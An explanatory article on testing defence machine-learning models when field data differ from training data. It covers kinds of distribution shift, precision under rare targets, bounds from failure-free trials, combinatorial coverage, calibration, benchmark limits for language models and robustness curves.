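# Fielding defence machine learning when operational data differ from training data: how to evaluate it and when to withhold deployment

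## How defence models are tested, and how field data come to differ

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in aerial images, track targets, monitor computer networks for intrusions and plan flights. Before a force uses a model, testers evaluate it on data that has already been gathered. The inputs the model receives in real use, called operational data, may come from a different sensor, country or season than the test data.

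*Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) warns that the US Department of Defense may deploy models that look effective on limited metrics but perform poorly on operational data. According to the paper, poor evaluation also reduces operators' trust and leads to more frequent and often expensive redesigns. The department paid for the work, which was done at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

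### Training, validation and test data

American test guidance deals mainly with supervised learning, in which developers collect inputs, such as image patches, and give each one a label stating the correct output, such as "military vehicle" or "civilian vehicle". An optimisation procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. An image model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, few of which mean anything to a human reader. Nobody can tell by inspecting them what the model will do with a new image, so people have to test it.

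The in-sample error is a model's error rate on the examples used to train it. It is a poor guide to performance on other data because training directly minimises it. A model with enough parameters can overfit, reaching a very low in-sample error by memorising its examples, including accidents of background and lighting. Further effort to lower the in-sample error may then raise the error on other data. Users care about the out-of-sample error, which is the error rate over all data from a given distribution, meaning the whole range of possible inputs and labels and how often each occurs. No fixed set of samples can give this error exactly, so it has to be estimated from labelled examples that played no part in training.

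So developers divide their data, using training data to set the model's parameters and validation data, which they keep out of the fitting, to choose between versions of the model. Validation data typically make up 10 to 20% of the training set, according to Brown and colleagues. Developers often use cross-validation instead of one fixed validation set. With five parts, for instance, they train on four and measure performance on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been held out once, and average the results. They then retrain the chosen version on all the training and validation data. They use the test data only after this step. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives 10 to 30% as the usual share for test data.

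One complication of vocabulary can trip up a reader of defence documents. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, has four sets where the textbooks have three. Its "test dataset" passes between developers and testers so that both measure the same thing. A further "independent test dataset" has no example in common with the others, never goes to the developers, and has to contain some examples unlike the training data. What Brown and colleagues mean by test data is closer to this fourth set, since they require that the developer has not seen it. (The manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature.)

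Developers usually make a test set by splitting one pool of data. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), by Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who worked on automated driving at the car-parts maker DENSO, notes that the training and test data then closely resemble each other, while their relation to the operational data is unknown or just assumed to be close. The paper proposes specifying the expected mix of conditions first and collecting test data to match, for example 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. If a force's images all come from one desert training range, its test set will contain only desert, however carefully the images are split.

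### Who tests, and when

A defence programme divides the work among a developer, an evaluator and operators. The developer builds the model and is often a contractor, but may be a government laboratory or team. Some programmes have several developers compete. The evaluator, usually a government team or an independent outside body, sets the requirements and tests the delivered model against them on data the developer has not seen. Operators are the service members who use the model in the field and monitor its performance there. The model goes back to the developer if the evaluator is dissatisfied with it or if operators find it inadequate after fielding.

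Brown and colleagues keep these roles apart because the parties want slightly different things. A developer wants a model that works, but also has a very strong motive to satisfy whatever criteria the evaluator has set. If the main criterion is accuracy on a known test set, a model that memorised those data may score higher than one that copes with real variation. The evaluator's choice of criteria therefore influences the design, even though the evaluator does not work on it directly. The evaluator should also tell the operator the conditions under which the model was tested. A crew that knows its detector was tested only in clear weather can discount its output in fog, which it would have no reason to do if it had been given only a percentage score.

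Researchers at Lincoln Laboratory wrote that in many cases they had seen the defence community depart from good practice in evaluating models. Their account is testimony from people close to the programmes, not a count, so it is better evidence that the problem existed than of how common it was.

Military testing also has an older division by purpose, into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check that a system meets its technical specifications and its contract. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange, to find out whether it can carry out its mission. For a vehicle detector, a developmental test might measure what fraction of the vehicles in ten thousand labelled images the model finds. An operational test might check whether a tired analyst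 with a commander waiting can use the model to find a convoy in time. A good result on the developmental test does not guarantee a good result on the operational one. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) likewise observed that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study of testing in the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how operational testing has traditionally followed developmental testing. An aircraft that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. If it passes, it can be fielded. The force then declares an initial operating capability and, sometimes years later, a full operating capability, at which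 point testing ends.

The committee judged that this sequence served most weapon systems well for 70 years but fails for AI. Part of the reason is that developers retrain a fielded model on new observations when conditions change, and each retrained version needs to be evaluated again under both the old and the new conditions. A process that ends with a final test does not allow for this. The committee wanted testing to continue throughout the system's life, including in the field.

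### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistical make-up of the data on which people trained and tested a model and that of its operational data. The formal treatment needs two letters. Let x stand for an input, such as an image of a vehicle, and y for its true label. The joint probability P(x, y) describes how often each combination of image and label turns up, and one can write it in two ways:

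P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the image. P(y) is how common each kind of vehicle is, and P(x|y) is the range of appearances among vehicles of one kind. Shift means that P(x, y) in the field differs from P(x, y) in the test. Kinds of shift are usually named according to which of these factors changed.

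Under covariate shift, the distribution of the input variables (covariates), P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Snow cover has the same effect on a model trained on bare ground, because it changes the images but not the correct label for a tank. A new sensor is another common cause. In synthetic aperture radar, which builds up images from echoes collected along a flight path, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes image statistics as highly sensitive to differences between sensors and to changes in resolution and viewing angle.

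Even if the right answers have not changed, a model can do worse in the field because its overall error is an average that depends on how often hard images come up. If P(x) is the probability of encountering image x and e(x) is the probability that the model errs on it, the overall error is the sum of P(x) · e(x) over all images. Suppose a detector errs on 2% of images of bare ground and 20% of images of snow (invented figures). On a test set with 5% snow, its error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%. In a theatre where 80% of the images show snow, it is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%. An evaluator who had reported the results for snow separately could have predicted this, and Brown and colleagues recommend measuring performance on subsets of the test data, but if the test set had contained no snow, the 20% would be unknown.

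In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. For example, military vehicles might become rare on the roads because a front has moved, but still look the same.

In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same image now needs a different label. Suppose an opponent starts moving troops in a make of pickup truck that only farmers used to drive. A detector trained earlier has learned to label that truck civilian, which was correct at the time. Training it on more images from the earlier period would only reinforce the mistake. The old test set has the same outdated labels, so a model could score perfectly on it and still miss the trucks carrying troops.

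A single event can fit more than one of these definitions. A coarser sensor, for instance, changes the images, which is covariate shift. But if two vehicles that looked different through the old sensor now produce the same blur, the label is less certain given the image, so P(y|x) has changed as well. Label shift can also change P(y|x). By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y) · P(y) / P(x), so a fall in the number of military vehicles makes "civilian" a more likely label for any ambiguous image. People still treat this case separately from that of the pickup trucks because the vehicles look the same and are used in the same way as before.

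Authors also use these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, divides shifts into only two groups, covariate shift and "semantic or concept shift". Kuwajima and colleagues treat covariate shift, distributional shift and concept drift as names for one phenomenon, and the Department of Defense guidebook uses "concept drift" for degraded performance caused by almost any change in the environment. When a contractor reports having tested for drift, an evaluator needs to ask which probability the contractor varied.

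Shift also differs from leaving the operating domain, the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the rare sign if it appears in only a handful of training images. The second kind of case is more troublesome for military systems, because the documentation can list "vehicles in winter" as covered when the training data include only three snowy afternoons.

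### A worked example of label shift

The arithmetic of rare targets surprises most people at first. For example, a detector might find 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2% of civilian ones. Testers measured both rates properly, and both still hold in the field. The detector then scans 10,000 vehicles in each of two places.

| | Half are military | 1% are military |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 5,000 | 100 |
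| Military vehicles flagged | 4,750 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged in error | 100 | 198 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 98% | 32% |
| Share of all vehicles classified correctly | 96.5% | 98.0% |

In the first place an analyst can nearly take an alarm at its word. In the second, about two alarms in three point at a civilian vehicle. The detector is the same in both. With p for the share of vehicles that are military, the share of alarms that are right is

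0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

and it falls to one half when p is about 2%. Below that, an alarm is more likely wrong than right.

The last row of the table shows that accuracy, the share of all vehicles classified correctly, rises in the second place even though the alarms become less trustworthy. This happens because civilian vehicles now dominate the count and the detector classifies most of them correctly. A program that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate there, at 99%. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the similar example of a predictor that always answers that terrorists are not about to attack, which is almost perfectly accurate and useless. It recommends also measuring recall (the share of real targets found, here 95%) and precision (the share of alarms that are right). Precision, unlike recall, depends on how common the targets are, so a precision figure from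 a test set with equal numbers of each class applies in the field only if the field has the same mix.

If only the share of targets changes and the new share is known, the formula gives the new precision without further testing. But targets often become rare because the other side has begun to hide them, and then the remaining vehicles look different too. In that case the 95% figure no longer holds, and nobody can find the new one by calculation alone.

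### What shift is not

Disappointing field results can come from distribution shift as well as overfitting, though people sometimes blame overfitting for all of them. An overfitted model does badly even on new data from the same distribution as its training data, so its error will be clearly higher on a properly held-out test set than on the training set. Brown and colleagues suggest asking developers to predict their test score in advance, since a large gap between prediction and result points to overfitting. Under distribution shift, a model may have equally low error on training, validation and test data and still fail in the field, because all three sets came from a different distribution than the field data. A simpler model or more data of the same sort can reduce overfitting, but more data of the same sort may do very little against shift.

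A small perturbation is a slight change to a single input, such as blur on a photograph, background noise in a recording, or pixel changes that an attacker has computed to cause an error. The Lincoln Laboratory report gives the example of a handwritten 7 that a fragile model misreads after a slight change to the background of the image. The report calls this kind of doubt "sample uncertainty" and reserves "distribution uncertainty" for changes in the data as a whole, such as a move from black-and-white digits to coloured ones. It recommends separate tests for each.

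A perturbation can be hard to distinguish from a change in distribution. One blurred frame is a perturbation, but a loose camera mounting that blurs every frame changes the distribution of images. Hodge and colleagues count such faults among the causes of covariate shift, along with a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. A model can therefore receive unfamiliar data even when nothing in the outside world has changed.

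### Why war produces shift

Every user of machine learning meets some distribution shift, but military users have particular reasons to expect a lot of it, most obviously because they cannot choose where they will fight. An online shop can train its model on last month's customers and apply it to this month's, whereas a force may train on images from its own ranges and past campaigns and then deploy to a place with different soil, buildings, farm machinery and weather.

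The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), from the same Air Force study, defines training data as sound if each example is a legitimate input, and complete if the examples cover all the inputs that could arise. Soundness requires care, but completeness is much harder to achieve because rare events yield few examples and events that have not happened yet yield none outside simulation. The committee called it a certainty that deployed models will meet operational conditions missing from their training data. It is hard to dispute that some such conditions will arise, but the committee's statement does not establish how often they will arise or how much performance will suffer, and a decision to field a model would depend on both.

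Data on an enemy are scarcer than data on shoppers or road signs. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that data about combat are limited and that commanders struggle to obtain accurate data even on their own forces. Sensor locations and deliberate deception may skew the data they do have. This would bias a vehicle detector, for example, because its training set would include only enemy vehicles that somebody managed to photograph and identify, and so few of the well-hidden ones, which matter most.

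Developers fill such gaps with synthetic data, either by altering real images or by simulating new ones. This helps, but the synthetic data can also differ from real data. Models learn correlations across many variables, and the Department of Defense guidebook warns that a model trained on synthetic data will work on real inputs only if the synthetic data share the correlations that matter. Developers and operators usually don't know in advance which correlations matter. In radar target recognition, differences between simulated and real data are a standard problem, as are changes of sensor and viewing angle.

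Unlike the weather, an opponent has a reason to cause shift. An enemy that suspects aircraft are finding its vehicles along roads will move them under trees, cover them with nets, put out decoys or borrow civilian trucks. In the terms used above, nets change what a military vehicle looks like, dispersal makes targets rare on the roads, and borrowed trucks change what an image of a truck means. The guidebook lists adversaries' responses to friendly tactics among the causes of drift, along with new missions and general changes in the world. The better a detector works, the stronger the enemy's motive to change whatever the detector relies on, so a good record from the first months of a campaign may no longer hold because the enemy has since adapted.

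In cybersecurity, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found distribution shift in datasets used for detecting network intrusions and identifying malware. The age of the data mattered as well as their quality. If only recent data are useful, there are fewer to train on, which limits how well the model can perform. The study recommends running tests on segments of a dataset to estimate how fast its value decays, and from that how long a system is likely to last before it needs complete retraining. The numerical results for network data do not apply to images of vehicles, because vehicle designs change far more slowly than malware. The same method could be used on those images if someone has kept dated examples.

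The evidence so far is mixed on whether larger models trained on broader data reduce the difficulty. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which takes a drone on a search-and-rescue mission as its example, cites recent benchmarks suggesting that even domain-specific foundation models (large models pre-trained on wide collections of data) may perform unevenly under different forms of shift. For example, a model may remain accurate when the season changes but become less accurate when the camera changes.

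Military conditions also make it slower to correct a model after a shift. Somebody has to notice that the model's behaviour has changed, record the inputs that caused the problem, send them back, label them, retrain the model and test the new version. Many commercial tools for this assume a constant, fast connection to the systems in use. The National Academies committee observed that this assumption does not hold in most Air Force operating environments, especially in a crisis or conflict, when forward units may have no good link to the place where retraining happens. It suggested that trained personnel might have to do some retraining and retesting in the field, under poor conditions. Until a corrected version arrives, operators have only the old model and what its evaluators told them about where it had worked.

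## What a test score does and does not support

Operators rely on evaluators to tell them where a model works, and evaluators base that judgement on test scores. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 97% of the vehicles in a test set. That score is a count of correct results on those images. Anyone who fields the detector assumes that it will also correctly classify about 97% of the vehicles it meets in use, which is a claim about a population of inputs, most of which do not exist yet.

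A claim that a detector is 97% accurate is true, within a statistical margin of error, if the testers drew their images at random from the population the detector will be used on, labelled them correctly, kept them from the developer and measured what the mission needs. Military testers can rarely draw a random sample from a future battlefield. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that the conditions of use are part of the claim rather than a qualification to add afterwards. On this view, "97% accurate" is incomplete without the sensor, region, season and targets.

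Lin and colleagues take their main example from self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California reported how far the cars drove and how often the automated system disengaged. Each company chose its own vehicles and routes, so a low disengagement rate could reflect a good system or easy roads. The reports could therefore be accurate and still not support a ranking of the companies. The paper presents no new measurements, but its argument applies with little change to a contractor that chooses the flights for its own detector's trial.

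### Too few samples, or the wrong ones

A test score can differ from the out-of-sample error because the testers had too few samples or because they had the wrong ones. Brown and colleagues treat these as variance and bias. Variance is the fluctuation that would appear if testers drew a second test set from the same population and scored the model again. For a true error rate e and n independent test examples, its typical size (the standard error) is

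√(e(1 − e) / n)

If a model's true error rate is 5%, the standard error of its measured error rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 test examples and 0.2 points with 10,000, so testers can reduce variance by collecting more data.

More data of the same kind does not reduce bias. The detector from the earlier example has a true error of 16.4% in the snowy theatre. A test set with only bare ground will give about 2%, and one a hundred times larger will give roughly the same figure with more precision, making the evaluator more confident in a wrong estimate. Brown and colleagues add that the direction of such a bias is unknown and its size is hard to quantify. Measuring it would require the data missing from the test set.

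The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Ten thousand video frames of the same twelve trucks on one afternoon amount to fewer than ten thousand independent trials, and for some purposes to closer to twelve.

### A test without failures

The same limits apply to a perfect score. Suppose a system gets through n independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

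(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300 this gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. (A quick approximation is 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.) A system with a failure rate above 1% would therefore pass all 300 trials less than one time in twenty. To conclude that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, one would also have to specify how likely the various rates were before the test.

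Tightening such a bound from 1% to 0.1% increases the number of trials needed without a failure from about 300 to about 3,000. A single failure among 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. For very rare and severe failures, the number of trials needed is impractical for most test programmes. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work estimating that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate differences in severe crashes.

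Now suppose that 20% of operational inputs come from a condition the testers never sampled, say snow, and that all 300 trials came from the other 80%. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum:

overall rate = 0.8 × (rate in tested conditions) + 0.2 × (rate in snow)

The test bounds the rate at 1% in tested conditions, but the rate in snow, which the test did not cover, could be as high as 100%. With weights of 80% for tested conditions and 20% for snow, the guaranteed bound on the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%.

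This is a worst case and not a forecast, since snow may turn out to do no harm. But the 300 trials give no information about that, and 300,000 more of the same kind would only bring the bound down to just over 20%. Thirty clean trials in snow would do far more. They bound the failure rate in snow at about 9.5%, and the overall rate at 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9.5% = 2.7%. (Two separate 95% bounds hold jointly with at least 90% confidence, so a tester who wants 95% overall needs somewhat more trials in each condition.)

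Engineers do not need to test an aircraft at every speed, because a theory of flight lets them work out what happens between the tested speeds. DTE&A's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page by the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing, explains that comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope. They can then interpolate between test points and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no such theory, and small changes in the input often produce chaotic changes in the output. An evaluator may still judge that a detector that copes with sand will cope with dry grass, but should present this to operators as a judgement rather than include it in a percentage score.

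### The operating domain and its coverage

The calculation with snow works only if somebody has listed the conditions that operational inputs come from, which make up the system's operating domain. Makers of automated cars call this the operational design domain, and the definition in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) includes the environment, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For a vehicle detector, the list might include the sensor, altitude, terrain, season, target types and kinds of camouflage.

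An operating domain is only the set of situations in which a model is declared to work. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) uses "operating envelope" for the set of situations to which a model actually generalises, which testers have to discover. Fielding is safest where the declared domain lies inside the envelope.

Nobody can enumerate every situation in a domain, but testers can count combinations of conditions. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where, according to Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, interactions among six or fewer inputs are enough to trigger most failures. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapted it to compare machine learning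 data sets. The tester chooses factors, such as terrain and season, and divides each into a few values. A t-way combination fixes the values of t factors at once. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations that appear in the data at least once:

coverage = (t-way combinations present in the data) / (t-way combinations possible)

Suppose the factors are terrain (desert or forest), season (summer or winter) and time (day or night), and the data contain only desert in summer by day and forest in winter by night. All six values appear, so one-way coverage is 100%, and the data would pass a checklist of individual values. Two-way coverage is only 50%, because the data contain six of the twelve possible pairs, including "desert, summer" but not "desert, winter". Three-way coverage is two out of eight, or 25%. Counting pairs stays practical as the number of factors grows. Ten factors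 with four values each have over a million complete combinations but only 720 pairs.

The useful comparison for a fielding decision is usually between the training data and data from the place of use. Lanus and her co-authors proposed measuring this with set difference combinatorial coverage, the share of one data set's combinations that are absent from the other.

In 2021, Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *ATTL*, applied the measure to 32,000 small satellite images, a quarter of which showed an aircraft. A neural network they trained on images from Southern California scored 98% on Southern images and 92.19% on images from Northern California, so its error rate rose nearly fourfold. The data set recorded no conditions except location, so the researchers computed twelve properties of each image (the mean and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance) and sorted each property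 into three bands. Pairing every band with each of the two labels (aircraft or no aircraft) gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations.

The Southern set contained 60 of the 72 combinations and the Northern set 67, although the Northern set had only about half as many images (10,849 against 21,151). Eight of the 67 Northern combinations (12%) were missing from the Southern data. Only one of the 60 Southern combinations (about 2%) was missing from the Northern data, and a model trained on the Northern images lost no accuracy on the Southern ones. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, note that this result looks odd if the larger data set is expected to train the better model, and argue that the coverage figures could have predicted it. In the earlier slides by Cody and colleagues, all eight combinations missing from the Southern data involve images that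 contain an aircraft, and four of them are aircraft in the darkest band of red, green, blue or overall brightness.

The experiment is weaker evidence than the match between the figures suggests. Fewer than 100 Northern images, under 1% of the set, contained a missing two-way combination, while accuracy fell by almost six points, or about 630 images. The missing combinations therefore cannot have caused most of the errors and were a sign of a wider difference between the regions. Two regions also give only two transfers, which a measure with no predictive value would rank correctly half the time.

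Ahamed and colleagues then added Northern images to the training data. Accuracy reached 97.08% with 879 images chosen because they contained missing five-way combinations, and 96.15% with 879 chosen at random. Most of the gain therefore came from adding Northern images, whichever way they were chosen. The researchers also removed the chosen images from the test set, which may have made the targeted model's test easier.

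In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the measure on a larger range of differences. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Their factors were the digit, whether its shape is closed like a 0 or an 8, the image's average pixel value, and the image's position on a map of image appearance produced by another network. They counted an image as covered if every pair of its factor values also occurred in the upright images.

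| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Uncovered images per 10,000 | Two-way combinations absent from upright images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 161 | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 375 | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 1,683 | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 3,152 | 9% |

Uncovered images were harder at every angle, so the method does find difficult test cases. But at 45 degrees the network classified only 49% of covered images correctly, compared with 99% of upright digits. The last column also hardly changes as accuracy falls sharply. The reverse measure, the share of upright combinations absent from the rotated images, rose from 4% at 15 degrees to 28% at 90 as accuracy fell. In the aircraft experiment, the warning had come from the share of new combinations absent from the training data. An evaluator would do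 well to compute both measures and treat neither as a forecast of the error rate.

The result also depended on the choice of factors. When the researchers left out the position on the appearance map, the correlation between coverage and error vanished, because rotating a digit hardly changes the other factors. Cody and Lanus's team present their results as a refutation of earlier critics, who had claimed that coverage does not correlate with error on natural inputs. The results do refute that general claim, but they also show how easily the critics could be right in a given case. A data set can reach 100% coverage without one image of camouflage netting if nobody lists netting as a factor.

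A combination counts as covered if it appears once. This suits ordinary software better than machine learning, because one occurrence of the right inputs may be enough to reveal a software fault, whereas a model learns from repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often each combination appears in the training data. In a pilot study on one open data set, uneven frequencies sometimes raised performance and sometimes lowered it, and adding data did not always remove the effect. American testers can now make such counts with CODEX, a software tool that plots a model's performance on each combination against how often the combination occurs. CODEX grew out of trial code for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in imagery, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous,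 and Evolving Systems* (2024).

### What a single number leaves out

Even on well-chosen data, an average can hide poor performance on a subgroup. At 30 degrees in the digit experiment, accuracy was 75% over all images but 51% on the uncovered ones, which barely affected the average because they made up less than 4% of the total. In military data, the rare class may be the one that matters. If one target in fifty is a missile launcher and the rest are trucks, a detector that finds 97% of trucks but only 40% of launchers still finds 95.9% of all targets. Reporting launchers separately reveals this weakness only if the test set contains enough of them. With twenty launchers, the standard error on that 40% is about 11 points, so testers have to collect rare targets deliberately rather than rely on random sampling.

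Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence scores are reliable. Many classifiers attach such a score to each output. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, points out that these scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. For example, a calibrated model is right about 90% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence. Testers can check calibration by sorting outputs into bands by confidence, comparing the average confidence in each band with the share correct, and averaging the gaps. Suppose two detectors are both 90% accurate, but one gives low confidence to most of the images it gets wrong and the other gives 99% confidence to every image. An analyst can find most of the first detector's errors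 by rechecking its low-confidence outputs, but can't use the second detector's scores to find its errors.

Calibration also holds only for a particular population. If the detector in the earlier rare-target example had displayed "98%" beside each alarm, that figure would have been accurate where half the vehicles were military but far too high where only one in a hundred was.

Another mistake is to take a component's score for a mission result. Chandrasekaran and co-authors divide testing into three stages, covering the model alone, the system that contains it, and the system in use, and find that most published research concerns the model alone. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's project simulated an optical sensor with a lens, a camera and a trained detection algorithm. Researchers damaged pixels, dimmed the image, and doubled and halved the resolution. These changes to the physical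 parts altered the performance of the detection algorithm, so a score from clean images would not describe the same software behind a worn lens. (The testbed was a proof of concept, and its makers had still to calibrate it against a real sensor.)

A model's detections pass through people and procedures before a force can act on them. If a model detects 95% of launchers, an analyst confirms 80% of those in time, and 70% of the confirmed reports reach a unit that can act on them, the force can act on 53% of the launchers. The right measure also depends on the job, and a detector with the same accuracy might suit one job but not another. Turri and colleagues compare two uses of one overhead vehicle detector. On a short reconnaissance mission, false alarms are the greater problem because they can overwhelm a user who has to decide quickly. In long surveillance, missed vehicles matter more because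 there is time to check alarms.

Finally, a score loses its value when developers have tuned their model to the test data. Brown and colleagues hold that any test set used to optimise a model counts from then on as training data. This can happen without anyone seeing the images. Suppose a developer submits twenty versions, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and the evaluator reports each score on the same 400 images. Each score has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the scores were independent, the best of the twenty would average about 92.8%, nearly 1.9 standard errors above the true accuracy. Real versions share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller. The developer keeps the version with the best score, and the programme records an improvement that does not exist. A developer who repairs each failure and reruns the same 300 trials will also eventually get a run without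 failures, but the 1% bound no longer applies because the system has been fitted to those trials.

Brown and colleagues prefer a new test set at each milestone. Where that is too expensive, the evaluator can send the developer unlabelled inputs and score the returned answers, or test the delivered model in-house. Sending unlabelled inputs is the weaker safeguard, since a determined developer can label them. Even with in-house testing, the evaluator reveals something about the test data with each reported score, so they also advise varying the data between rounds.

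### General-purpose language models

The methods above require testers to list the conditions of use, know something about the training data and recognise a right answer. All three are in doubt for a general-purpose language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and can summarise reports, draft orders or help rank targets. If the vendor does not disclose the training data, testers cannot calculate which combinations are missing from it or rule out that it included the test questions. Because the tasks are open-ended, testers cannot calculate what fraction of them a test covers. An answer may be a page of prose that two competent officers would mark differently.

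A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. This figure measures speed and cannot be used to work out what share of the targets were correct.

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little support for treating a benchmark score (the result on a standard set of questions) as a forecast of performance on such work. In their literature review, Lin and colleagues note that conclusions from benchmarks can change when researchers collect new test items, and that reuse and leakage of items weaken those conclusions further. War on the Rocks cites results from HalluLens, a benchmark of invented answers, on which leading models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual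 queries. When asked about things that do not exist, they make up an answer as much as 94% of the time. A single figure for "reliability" would mean little when the rates vary this widely. The rates also do not transfer directly to an analyst's task, because a model that answers from documents it is given may do much better, or may fail in ways that short questions do not reveal.

The same commentary says that the Pentagon relies on vendors' benchmarks and has no independent way to check them. It reports that in 2024 evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are second-hand and predate the operation. They also measure object recognition, which is a separate component from a language model, so they are not evidence about the model's advice.

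The Pentagon has recognised part of the problem. In March 2026 the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported on "Mystic Depot", a request for industry to propose government-defined benchmarks and software to run them. Vendors were to identify the capabilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, and make the benchmarks valid, reliable and resistant to gaming. The tests should also measure whether people and machines together do better than either alone. The request is evidence of what officials want to measure, but it is not yet evidence that any benchmark predicts performance in the field.

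Until such evidence exists, an evaluator can make a narrower claim. The evaluator might test how well one fixed version of a model summarises patrol reports from one headquarters, rather than whether the model is good at intelligence work. The reports would date from after the model's training ended, so that it cannot have seen them. Analysts would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious error and mark the summaries without knowing whether a person or the model wrote them. Three hundred independent summaries without a serious error would support an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of serious errors, for that task and that version. A new version would need a new test, and the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time for one. If the headquarters later used the same tool for other work in a fifth of its requests, the guaranteed bound over all requests would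 be 20.8%, because the test puts no limit on the error rate for the other work.

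## Testing a model on deliberately shifted data

An ordinary test does not bound a model's error rate in conditions that the testers left out, but testers can create some of those conditions before the model goes into use. They choose or alter test data so that it differs from the training data in a known way, for example by taking the images with a different camera. One shifted test set shows how the model performs under one change. A series of sets that differ increasingly from the training data shows how quickly its error rate rises.

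### The Lincoln Laboratory procedure

Brown and colleagues set out a procedure of this kind for evaluators in the US Department of Defense. The evaluator first chooses realistic changes to test, drawing on intelligence reports, subject-matter experts, and knowledge of the original training and test data. The changes might include a new sensor with different noise, or a threat missing from the earlier data. For the vehicle detector, intelligence might show that an opponent has bought a new type of camouflage net, an engineer might know that the next camera will have half the resolution, and the data records might show that nobody photographed vehicles in snow.

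The evaluator then builds a test set for each change, by collecting, altering or simulating data, and measures how far each set lies from the training data. For rotated images, the distance is the angle of rotation. For altered pixel values, a common choice is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For whole data sets, Brown and colleagues suggest either a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or a measure designed by experts. For camouflage, experts might use the share of a vehicle's surface that the net covers.

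A robustness curve plots the model's error against this distance. The results of Cody, Lanus and colleagues for rotated digits form such a curve when plotted against the angle. Evaluators hope to see graceful degradation, meaning error that rises slowly, without a sudden jump, as data become less familiar. The digit network did not degrade gracefully, since it lost 31 points between 30 and 45 degrees.

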